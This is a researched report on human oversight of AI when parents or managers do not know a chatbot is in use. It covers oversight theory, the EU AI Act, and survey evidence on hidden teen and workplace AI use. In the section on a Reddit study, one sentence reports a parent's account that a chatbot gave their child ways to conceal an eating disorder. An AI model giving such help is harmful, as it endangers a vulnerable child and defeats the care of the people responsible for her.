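# Human oversight of AI when the responsible person does not know it is being used

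## What does human oversight of AI assume about the person responsible?

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does and steps in when something goes wrong. Policymakers and companies rely on it heavily. Chatbot companies offer controls to parents, employers tell managers to check work that staff produce with AI, and European Union law will require human overseers for the systems it classes as high-risk. Each arrangement needs a responsible person, meaning someone with authority over a user and a duty to watch over that user or the user's work, such as a parent, a manager or a supervising lawyer. The arrangement works only if this person knows that AI is being used.

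Two invented cases show how the responsible person can be unaware that AI is being used. In the first, a 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot on her phone at one in the morning that she has stopped eating lunch because of the girls at her table. She has talked to it most nights for a month. The responsible person is her father, who is asleep across the hall and has never heard of the app.

An analyst at a lending company pastes a client's file into a chatbot through her personal account, asks whether the client looks able to repay a loan, and uses the answer in a memo. The responsible person is her manager, who will read and sign the memo thinking the analyst did the whole assessment herself.

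Neither user has lied. Hidden use is any AI use that the responsible person does not know about, whether the user concealed it or never mentioned it.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system does a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

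The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the job itself, the AI system that does it or helps with it, any people who use the system, and the rules and routines around the work. The oversight layer contains the overseers, their goals, any tools they have (such as a warning system), and the organisation they work in. Information flows from the task layer to the overseers, who assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene if needed, and then reassess. In one worked example, a hospital uses an AI tool to flag possible bleeding in head scans. The doctors who read the scans with the tool's help are in the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is in the oversight layer.

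In the lending company, the task layer includes the loan assessment, the analyst, the company's rules and a chatbot, but the manager doesn't know about the chatbot. She still provides some oversight, because she will read the memo and may well catch a wrong figure. However, she is looking for the mistakes an analyst would make, so she has no particular reason to ask whether a chatbot made up a confident sentence about the client's income, or where the client's file has gone. The father has even less to go on, because his daughter's conversations produce nothing that he would be given to review.

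The definition requires oversight to be "deliberate". Human oversight "does not arise incidentally", Gaube and colleagues write; someone has to designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. One person can be both user and overseer in this framework. A radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and also overrides its errors fills both roles, provided somebody has given the radiologist the second one. It would be good for the analyst to check the chatbot's answer carefully, but that would not make her its overseer, because nobody has given her that role.

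The definition fits a family less well. Gaube and colleagues had high-risk uses in mind and applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Nobody appoints or trains a father to oversee a chatbot. He has a standing duty to look after his daughter, which becomes oversight of the chatbot once he decides to monitor it, and he cannot decide to monitor an app he has never heard of.

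### The four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer can hold the role and still be useless in it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power.* The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button provides this. A broken one doesn't, and neither does a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does.
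- *Epistemic access.* The overseer has sufficient knowledge of their decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- *Self-control.* The overseer can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Someone severely short of sleep may fail this, as may someone whose monitoring job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
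- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour could meet the other three conditions and fail this one.

The father fails only one of these four conditions. He has causal power, since he can take the phone away, delete the app, or sit down and talk. He is a capable adult who follows through on things, and his intentions are well suited to the role. But he lacks epistemic access. Because he does not know the chatbot is being used, he never gets to make a choice about it, and meeting the other three conditions does not help him. Strengthening them, for example with a better off switch, would not help either. The manager is in the same position, although she has even more formal power, since she could forbid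 the tool, return the memo or warn the client.

Sterz and colleagues remark that self-control is often needed for causal power and epistemic access, and that a seizure, for example, takes away all three. Hidden use is a slightly odd case for their theory because the overseer can be alert and in full control of themselves but not know that there is an AI to oversee.

It also has a consequence for blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. By that account the father is not morally responsible for failing to stop the one o'clock conversation, even though he is the responsible person in the sense of holding the duty. That seems right as far as it goes, but some ignorance is a person's own fault. Imagine that the manager has heard her team joke about chatbots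 for a year and has never asked a question. The three conditions can handle this if one applies them to the asking: she knew enough to ask, she had the power to, and nothing stopped her. So she may well be to blame for not asking. The client is no better protected for that, because the oversight was just as absent as it would have been with a blameless manager. (None of this settles legal liability. Sterz and colleagues caution against using their definition as a blueprint for law, where the meaning of responsibility varies a good deal.)

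Poorly designed oversight also puts everyone else at risk. Gaube and colleagues warn that it can create an illusion of human control, in which people are held responsible but lack the agency to prevent harm. If the lending company's policy says that a manager reviews all client work, a regulator or client who reads it will reasonably think that a human is checking whatever AI does there.

### Inattention and three kinds of ignorance

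Much of the research on failed oversight concerns overseers who know about the system but check it badly. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that this is most likely with systems that usually work, because it is then quite rational to focus on other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

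Willing overseers also struggle. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of experts in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. The participants had a sample solution and knew that an AI had awarded the points and why the university wanted a human to check them. Many of them checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues grouped the participants' needs into a clear understanding of their role, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. These are sensible requests, and each would help someone who already has the oversight job and knows it.

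Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into questions about whether the overseer has the right information, can notice the relevant cue in it, and interprets that cue correctly. These questions help distinguish inattention from unawareness. An inattentive overseer has the information but fails to notice the cue or misinterprets it, whereas an unaware person lacks some or all of the information.

The father and the manager began in the most complete ignorance, not knowing that anyone was using AI at all. An inattentive father would know about the app and might have set up parental controls, then left the notifications unread. A reminder could get him to resume overseeing its use, which the unaware father never started doing.

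A responsible person can also know about the AI but be wrong about what it is used for. Suppose the father has seen his daughter practise French verbs with the chatbot and thinks it is a homework tool, or the manager knows that the analyst uses one to tidy up emails. Each can oversee conscientiously but watch for the wrong risk, as the father does when he looks for copied homework. This can look like inattention, but an inattentive overseer would do better by trying harder, whereas this father could check every French exercise and learn nothing about lunch. His ignorance may also last longer than complete ignorance would, because he thinks he already knows what the chatbot is for and has little reason to ask.

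Finally, the responsible person may know that the AI is being used and for what purpose, but not what the user and the chatbot said. The father knows that his daughter talks to it about her feelings and has decided to accept this. The manager has allowed chatbots for client work. Neither of them has a transcript of the messages, unlike an inattentive overseer, who has one but only skims it.

How much this last gap matters depends on the case. Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be ignorant of some things, provided that they know enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. The father can be effective without reading a month of late-night conversation, which his daughter would object to, but he does need to find out that she has stopped eating. Closing each successive gap intrudes further on her privacy. Telling him that the app exists reveals little, telling him that she confides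 in it reveals more, and passing on what she wrote reveals the most.

### How the EU AI Act builds in the assumption

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most prominent law to require human oversight of AI. It splits the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. For a consumer chatbot, that is usually the company that runs the service. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a school.

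Article 14 mostly covers providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues found that this list reflects causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but has little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also noticed that the list leaves out the system's input, which is where the client's data went in the analyst's case.

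The list applies to persons "to whom human oversight is assigned". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign this role to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The legislators foresaw an inattentive overseer and named that person's characteristic weakness. They did not provide for an overseer who does not know the system is there, because the procedure starts with a deployer who already knows about the system and chooses someone to oversee it.

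The Act's duties to inform don't ensure that the responsible person knows AI is being used. Employers must tell workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, so the 14-year-old should learn that she is talking to a machine. None of these rules requires anyone to tell the girl's father, or requires an analyst to tell her manager.

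Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duty to assign an overseer remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. The amendments also softened the AI literacy duty, which already applied. Providers and deployers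 now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, where previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

### Why an unaware deployer assigns nobody

The lending company may count as a deployer of a chatbot it has never heard of. According to TechRadar's *Shadow AI is a security problem*, any organisation whose employees use AI has a deployer's obligations, whether or not it approved the tools. (Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use at work outside the employer's approval and controls.) On this reading, an employee who assesses creditworthiness with an unapproved consumer chatbot could trigger the high-risk rules.

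By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) imply that the lending company is not a deployer. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, which the guidelines take to mean assuming responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. The lending company has made no such decision. The nearest example in the guidelines is a firm that commissions an advertisement and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI; that firm is not a deployer. But the guidelines also treat employees who act under a company's instructions and control as part of the company, not as separate deployers. The analyst was doing the company's work, but nobody instructed her to use a chatbot, so it is unclear whether her use counts as the company's. The guidelines are also non-binding and interpret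 Article 50, not Article 26, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative ruling.

Whether the company is a deployer makes very little difference to the client. If it isn't, Article 26 does not require it to assign anyone, and if it is, it assigns no one because it doesn't know it has the duty. The question matters later, when somebody has to work out who broke the law. Article 26 also requires a deployer to monitor how the system operates, which the company cannot do. A deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months too, but only those under its control, which excludes the history of the analyst's personal account.

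The manager's signature on the memo doesn't exempt the company from the high-risk rules either. Human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), which summarises the Commission's guidance on classification.

A company cannot assign someone to oversee AI use it does not know about. Approval is a separate matter, because a manager may know about AI use that the organisation has not authorised. A company that discovers half its analysts are using a forbidden chatbot can promptly name an overseer or stop the practice.

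The Act does not require anyone to assign an overseer when AI is used at home for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It exempts people who use AI this way from the duties of deployers, and the European Commission gives students who write their homework with AI as an example. Neither the 14-year-old nor her father is a deployer, so Article 26 would not give her an overseer even if he knew all about her use of AI. The provider still has its own obligations under the Act. Beyond those, her protection depends on the tools the provider builds for parents and on what her father happens to find out.

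## How many parents do not know that their children use AI?

The father in the opening example is not unusual. American surveys suggest that perhaps a fifth to a third of teenagers who use chatbots have a parent who doesn't know or isn't sure that they do. Parents are probably even less likely to know about the personal conversations, and for a girl who has stopped eating lunch, knowing about those matters more than knowing that she uses a chatbot.

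### What the 13-point gap proves

The most useful figures come from *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents online from 25 September to 9 October 2025. It asked the parents whether, as far as they knew, their teenager ever used AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai. Some 51% said yes and 18% said no. Pew's full results show that another 28% were not sure and 4% had never heard of chatbots. When Pew asked the teenagers, 64% said they used them.

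It is tempting to conclude that 13% of teenagers use chatbots without their parents' knowledge. But the gap compares two totals, and it doesn't pair each teenager's answer with that of their own parent. Imagine 100 families that match Pew's percentages. In 64 of them the teenager uses chatbots, and in 51 the parent says so. If all 51 of those parents are right, that leaves 13 teenage users whose parents said no, weren't sure or had never heard of chatbots. Every parent who says yes and is wrong adds one more teenager to this group, so:

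*teenage users whose parent does not say they use AI = 13 + parents who wrongly say yes*

The minimum is therefore 13 of the 64 users (20%). The maximum is 49 (77%), because only 49 parents did not say yes.

The top of that range is mathematically possible but not believable. It would require the parents of all 36 teenagers who don't use chatbots to say that their teenagers do. If one in ten of those parents made that mistake, the hidden share would be about 26% of users, and if one in four did, about 34%. These error rates are guesses, but they show why the true figure is probably much closer to the minimum than to the maximum.

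This calculation also counts every unsure parent as unaware, which is a little harsh. A father who isn't sure whether his daughter uses a chatbot can ask her, but one who is sure that she doesn't has no reason to. Only 18 of the 100 parents said no, and Pew's totals are consistent with all 18 being right. So anywhere from none to 18 of the 64 teenage users could have parents who are sure they don't use chatbots.

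Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents, so teenagers who hide their chatbot use from a parent may be reluctant to admit it in the survey. If so, hidden use would be higher than any of these estimates.

### Parents matched with their own children

*The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024) removes most of this guesswork by comparing each teenager's answer with their own parent's. The survey, conducted in spring 2024 for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of technology, covered 1,045 pairs of parents and teenagers aged 13 to 18. Of the teenagers, 763 had used at least one kind of generative AI. More than six in ten of their parents did not know this: 23% thought their child had not used it and 39% weren't sure. Another 37% thought their child had used it.

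The 62% figure is far above a fifth or a third, and it can't simply be applied to Pew's families. If 62% of Pew's teenage users had an unaware parent, that would be about 40 of the 64 users in every 100 teenagers. Then 27 of the 36 parents of non-users would have to be wrong in saying that their child uses AI. Parents may have become more aware of their children's use in the 18 months between the two surveys.

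The questions also differed. Madden and colleagues asked teenagers about particular kinds of tool, including search engines with AI-generated results, which more teenagers had used (56%) than chatbots (51%). They asked parents whether their child had ever used "generative AI". A parent could watch a child read the AI summary at the top of a search page and still answer no. Pew gave parents and teenagers the same three product names. The 2024 match is therefore good evidence that many parents did not know their children used AI, but it probably overstates how many were unaware of chatbots in particular.

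### Newer surveys and younger children

More recently, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026), a non-profit whose members include Apple, Google and TikTok, surveyed about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia in March and April 2026. Of the parents, 27% said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of the children said they had. By the same calculation as before, at least 29% of the children who had used AI that week had a parent who did not say so. The true share could be much higher, but the totals are not enough to work out how much. FOSI did not weight the results to match either country's population, so they describe only the people who answered. Disney and TikTok helped to pay for the work. The gap of 11 points is close to Pew's, even though the question, the ages and one of the countries were different.

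Pew's sample starts at 13, but many younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Chatterjee's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a slightly lower share for 9- to 12-year-olds, nearly half, rising to nearly three-quarters by age 13.

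European parents seem to make a different mistake, underestimating some uses of AI and overestimating others. Common Sense Media also surveyed families in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain (*A New Look at European Families' Views on AI*). In the Lisbon Council's chart of the results, *Youth self report vs parental estimates of AI use*, 56% of the young people said they used AI to look for information, but only 39% of parents thought their child did. However, 20% of parents thought their child used AI for companionship, while 5% of young people said they did.

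European parents may worry too much, or some young people may not want to say in a survey that they use a chatbot for company. Even if everyone answered honestly, the totals would not show whether the worried parents are the ones whose children do this. The 20% of parents who suspect companionship could include the parents of every child in the 5%, or of none of them.

### Knowing about the chatbot but not the conversation

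A father who knows only that his daughter practices French with a chatbot could truthfully answer yes to Pew's question, so he would count as aware even if she also confided in it.

Teenagers surveyed by Pew reported these more personal uses less often than schoolwork or searching for information. In *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), by McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 16% of all teenagers said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Among parents, 18% would be okay with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot and 58% would not. This was the only use on Pew's list that a majority of parents rejected, although about three in ten parents in lower-income households would accept it.

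The reported share of young people who confide in AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the Common Sense Media survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 37% of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children surveyed. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot.

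McBain and colleagues also found that most of these young people had not told anyone. Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) gives the figure as 63.3% of those who had sought such advice, or around 12% of everyone surveyed. Jonathan Cantor, one of the researchers, said in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that many seemed to be doing this "without the knowledge of parents, clinicians or other adults".

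That is a reasonable inference, but the survey measured what young people had told others, not what their parents knew. Some parents may have found out without being told, for example by seeing the screen. Some of the roughly 37% who did not report keeping it to themselves may have told a friend but not a parent. The sample also runs up to age 21, and many of the oldest respondents no longer have a parent with authority over them. Even with these limits, the survey is the best evidence that a chatbot can become a regular source of advice without any responsible person hearing about it. Psychiatric News reports that 42.8% of those who sought this advice did so at least monthly.

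Many families don't discuss chatbots. In Pew's survey, 42% of parents said they did not talk with their teenager about using chatbots, and another 4% had never heard of them. Common Sense Media found that 44% of children had never had a parent or guardian talk to them about using AI safely. Among children who used AI, the figure was 41%.

Children may also speak up less often than their survey answers suggest. Nine in ten children in FOSI's survey said they could talk to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. But among children who told Common Sense Media they had seen something on a chatbot that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, 33% had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, 53% had not, and the rest preferred not to say. That group included only about 140 children, so the percentages are rough, and content that is unsuitable for a child doesn't always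 make the child feel unsafe. Even so, parents who rely on their children to report problems will probably miss many of them.

### What parents notice

Surveys can count parents who are unaware that their children use AI, but they provide little information about which kinds of use parents miss. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by comparing what parents and teenagers wrote on the discussion site Reddit about young people's use of AI companions. These included dedicated apps such as Character.AI, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when people used them for company or support.

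They began with all 3.2 million posts made in six parenting and two teenager subreddits between January 2023 and mid-July 2026. After removing deleted posts, duplicates and the like, they searched for the names of AI products and general terms such as "chatbot", which left 10,780 posts. A language model then picked out 1,628 posts that mentioned a companion product or described someone using AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 1,489 came from the teenager subreddits and 139 from the parenting ones.

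The researchers classified the posts using categories from earlier studies, which they revised as they read, ending with 20 codes for kinds of use, risks, benefits and parents' responses. A post could have several codes. Two people independently coded 100 posts and settled their disagreements. The researchers then checked a language model's coding against the result before using the model to code the whole collection. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The two people scored between 0.58 and 0.94 for most of the codes common enough to assess.

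Parents and teenagers gave quite different accounts:

| What the post discusses | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Risk: sexual or age-inappropriate content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk: attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Benefit: emotional support or company | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what a parent can see from outside the conversation. A parent may notice AI use because it leaves a trace beyond the chat, as when a child is still on the phone at 2 a.m., or because it stands out when the parent reads the chat, as sexual messages do. Venting about a fight with a friend does neither, because it takes no unusual amount of time and looks like any other conversation. That would explain why parents mention dependence almost as often as teenagers do, mention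 sex much more often, and rarely mention comfort.

The parents' responses fit this account. Parents described restricting the child's access in 39% of their posts and supervising the child in 37%, which mostly meant reading chat logs. Often a parent discovered an app and then blocked it. In only 3% of posts did parents describe using the AI together with the child. Parents named companion apps about half as often as teenagers did (24% of posts, compared with 49%), but named general assistants at about the same rate. The exception was PolyBuzz, a companion app that parents named more often than teenagers did, usually in a post about finding it on a child's phone.

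The theory is discouraging when applied to the 14-year-old. If her father woke up and saw the light under her door, he might learn that she was up late with her phone and take it away at night, which could help her sleep. He would not learn that she had stopped eating lunch unless she told him or he read a conversation that looked ordinary until the sentence about food. Some teenagers in the study complained of AI systems that promoted ideal body shapes. This worry did not appear in the parents' posts, although one parent reported that a chatbot had given their child ways to conceal an eating disorder.

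The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. A simpler explanation is that people often post in parenting forums because they are alarmed and want help. A parent who finds sexual messages may well post about them, while one who finds a conversation about a quarrel may feel relieved and post nothing. That would produce a similar contrast even if both kinds of use were equally visible to parents. Berkane and colleagues acknowledge that parenting forums attract posts about trouble and that this could inflate the risk figures. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need to ask parents what they had seen and compare it with what their children had done.

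The parents' figures also rest on very few posts. The 5% who mentioned emotional support as a benefit represent seven of 139 posts. The language model's coding of that category agreed only moderately with the human coding (kappa = 0.57), so the size of the contrast is uncertain. The researchers argue that the shortage of posts is itself a finding. This has some support, since relevant posts made up about 13 in every 10,000 usable posts in the teenager subreddits and fewer than 4 in the parenting ones. But many questions in parenting forums are about babies and toddlers, who are too young to use chatbots, and this may explain part of the difference.

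The researchers also could not verify that the people posting in the teenager subreddits were teenagers, and the parents were writing about children of any age, some very young. Reddit users do not represent families in general.

The study's most important limitation here is that it leaves out parents who know nothing about their children's AI use, since a mother who has never heard of Character.AI does not write a post about her son's use of it. The study can suggest what parents overlook once they know or suspect that their children use AI, but it cannot show how many parents are unaware of it.

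### How hiding a chatbot differs from hiding other technology

Children kept parts of their digital lives from their parents long before chatbots. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara et al., 2026) cites research showing that children regularly get around restrictions on their devices. In FOSI's survey, 38% of children said that they posted on social media, and the same share said that they had used generative AI in the past week. Among parents, 30% reported the posting and 27% reported the AI use. By this rough comparison, parents missed AI use somewhat more often than posting.

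Secrecy explains only part of the gap. FOSI found that parents also underestimated how much their children did online for schoolwork, which few children would bother to hide. Many parents don't keep track of everything their children do online, and this is probably why they don't know about a good deal of their children's AI use.

Chatbot use, however, can more easily go unnoticed. A teenager who wants a secret social media profile has to create a second account, and one who wants a forbidden app has to install it. Common Sense Media points out that ChatGPT works without an account and that other AI tools are built into products teenagers already use, such as Google Search. A parent who checks the phone for unfamiliar apps may find nothing.

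Even parents who recognise an app can tell little about how their child uses it, because the child may practise French verbs and talk about skipping lunch in the same app. Driscoll and colleagues note that a chatbot combines searching, creative writing and emotional support in a single private conversation, whereas older parental controls were designed to block particular websites or limit particular apps.

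A hidden contact on social media is also usually another person. Schoolmates who follow a secret account may mention it to a sibling, and a friend who hears that a girl has stopped eating may tell her own mother. If the girl confides only in a chatbot, nobody else at school or at home has heard about it from her, so they can't pass it on.

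## How much AI use at work is hidden from employers?

Perhaps a fifth to a third of workers use AI without their employer's knowledge, judging by the few surveys that measure this directly. News reports often give higher figures, of half the workforce or more, but these usually count any AI use that the organisation has not approved. Managers know about much of this unapproved use, so the higher figures are a poor guide to how many managers are as unaware as the one at the lending company.

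### Shadow IT before AI

Employees were using technology without their employers' knowledge well before chatbots. Shadow IT is the term for hardware, software or services that staff use without the IT department's approval or knowledge. For example, a sales team might build its own ordering system, or an employee might keep work files in a personal cloud account.

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) reviewed 107 journal articles and conference papers on the subject in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*. They use "shadow IT" to mean systems that a business unit (from one employee to a whole division) covertly sets up or uses without involving the IT department. When the unit runs its own system openly, they call it "business-managed IT".

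An IT department can deal with covert systems only in general ways, such as writing a policy, training staff about the risks, improving the official software, or monitoring the network to find them. It has to find a particular system before it can judge how important and well built that system is, and then shut it down, take it over, share responsibility for it, or leave it with the people who made it. Similarly, the lending company can't assign anyone to oversee the analyst's chatbot because it doesn't know the analyst is using one.

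People who use systems covertly aren't always hiding them on purpose. One study in the review found that 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. Klotz and colleagues use "covert" to describe what the IT department knows, so someone in charge may still know about a covert system, and a department head may have ordered it. The same complication applies to nearly all the research on shadow AI.

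In 2015, the networking company Cisco published data on cloud services used by its large corporate customers. Their IT departments estimated that their companies used an average of 51, but network data showed 730. In later Cisco figures reported by CIO Dive, the estimate was 91 and the actual number was 1,120. Both had grown, but the estimate had grown faster, so the actual number was about 12 times the estimate, down from 14.

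Cisco had a commercial interest in these results. The 2015 article ended by recommending a Cisco assessment as the first step for any company with this problem, and Cisco launched a paid detection service alongside the later figures. Andras Cser, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, disputed the scale and put average shadow IT closer to 30% to 40%. If Cser meant the share of services that IT departments didn't know about, the comparable figure in Cisco's 2015 data was 93%.

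Cisco looked at network traffic, which doesn't depend on what staff are willing to admit. But a count of services can't show how many people used each one or whether their managers knew.

### What the shadow AI surveys measured

Most research on shadow AI relies on workers' own reports. The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, but the workplace results come from the roughly 32,000 who were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The questions about misuse went only to workers who used AI.

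Companies ran most of the other surveys, and the trade press reported the results. *The Use of Unapproved AI Tools by Employees* (Nanji) covers a survey by Cybernews, a security news site. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) covers one by the security company BlackFog, and *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (Help Net Security) covers one by Lenovo. Three more surveys appeared in mid-2026. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (HRD) covers Resume Now's, *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) covers Thomson Reuters', and *Australian workers embrace AI, but hide it at work* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers Employment Hero's.

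| Survey | Sample | Date | What workers reported | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Workers in 47 countries who use AI | Published 2025 | Ever using AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% | University of Melbourne and KPMG |
| Same survey | Same sample | Published 2025 | Ever having "avoided revealing" their use of AI tools at work | 61% | Same sponsors |
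| Cybernews | 1,003 US workers | August 2025 | Using AI tools their employer hasn't approved | 59% | Security news site |
| BlackFog | 2,000 workers at UK and US companies with over 500 staff | Published January 2026 | Using AI tools their employer hasn't approved | 49% | Seller of security software |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time workers at large organisations worldwide | Published 2026 | Using AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | A fifth to a third | Computer maker |
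| Resume Now | 1,020 workers | May 2026 | Using AI tools they found for themselves | 76% | Careers website |
| Thomson Reuters | Professionals across industries | Published 2026 | Using AI tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned | 34% | Seller of software and information to professionals |
| Employment Hero | Australian workers | Published July 2026 | Using AI without their employer knowing | One in three | Seller of HR software |

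Survey estimates of hidden AI use range from a fifth to three-quarters, largely because the surveys measured different things. Resume Now's 76% includes anyone who found their own AI tool. In the same survey, 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, and many of those employers may be happy for staff to use ChatGPT.

The 44% figure in the Melbourne study measures rule-breaking, not shadow AI. Only 40% of workers said their organisation had a policy, guidance or a ban on generative AI, while 41% said it had none and 19% didn't know. Where there is no policy, a worker can paste client files into any chatbot without breaking one. Workers can also break a policy while using an approved tool, if they give it data that the policy forbids. KPMG's American firm nevertheless presents the figure as evidence of "a significant prevalence of shadow AI" in an advisory brochure,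 *Shadow AI is already here* (2025). The brochure also gives the figure as 44% of employees, rather than 44% of employees who use AI.

The Future Skills Organisation, an Australian industry training group, found that 20% of AI use for work was unofficial, according to Insurance News' *Workers turn to 'unofficial' AI use with industry slow on uptake*. Because this is a share of use rather than of people, someone who uses an approved assistant all day and a personal chatbot once a week adds very little to it, but would count in full towards Cybernews's 59%.

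Some of the samples also probably contain too many AI users. Gallup, which doesn't sell AI security, surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that half of them used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 46% the previous quarter. Yet six months earlier, Cybernews had found that 59% of American workers used *unapproved* AI. These results can't both be right for the same workforce. Similarly, 86% of BlackFog's respondents used AI at work at least weekly, whereas 28% of Gallup's used it a few times a week or more. People at large companies may use AI more than most, but that may not fully explain such a wide gap.

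### How much unapproved use managers know about

In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. This is the best evidence that unapproved use is not the same as hidden use, but its meaning depends on which group the 57% is a share of.

Nanji gives the 57% straight after the 59% and doesn't mention a new base, so it looks like 57% of all workers. That would leave only 2 workers in every 100 using unapproved tools without their manager's support. EMARKETER's *Shadow AI becomes leadership's blind spot and brand's risk* states the base plainly: it is 57% of the people who use unapproved tools. So of every 100 workers in the survey:

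*59 use unapproved tools; about 34 of them have a manager who knows and approves; about 25 do not*

At most, then, a quarter of the workers surveyed were hiding unapproved tools from their manager. The true share is probably lower, because some of those 25 must have managers who know but disapprove or don't much care. (This takes the workers' word for what their managers know.)

The calculation leaves out hidden use of approved tools. If the lending company bought its staff a chatbot licence, the analyst could still use the chatbot to write half the memo without telling her manager.

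Employers may know that their staff use AI informally without knowing where. In Employment Hero's survey, nearly half of Australian businesses said their employees used personal AI accounts for work. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found the same awareness in more sensitive workplaces. The researchers interviewed 32 senior people at 27 communications, energy and water operators between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the operators reported shadow AI, and one interviewee guessed that 80% or 90% of people used it.

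These leaders are better placed than the analyst's manager, because they can write policies and buy approved tools. But a leader who believes that 80% of staff use chatbots still doesn't know whether a chatbot helped with a particular report.

### More direct estimates of hidden use

A few surveys have asked workers directly about secret AI use. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, cites two from 2024. Deloitte Access Economics found that around 27% of employees were using generative AI secretly at work, and Fusion Digital Agency found that 21% of white-collar workers were. Employment Hero's figure of one in three is more recent and may reflect an increase since 2024, but the surveys differ in too many ways to be sure.

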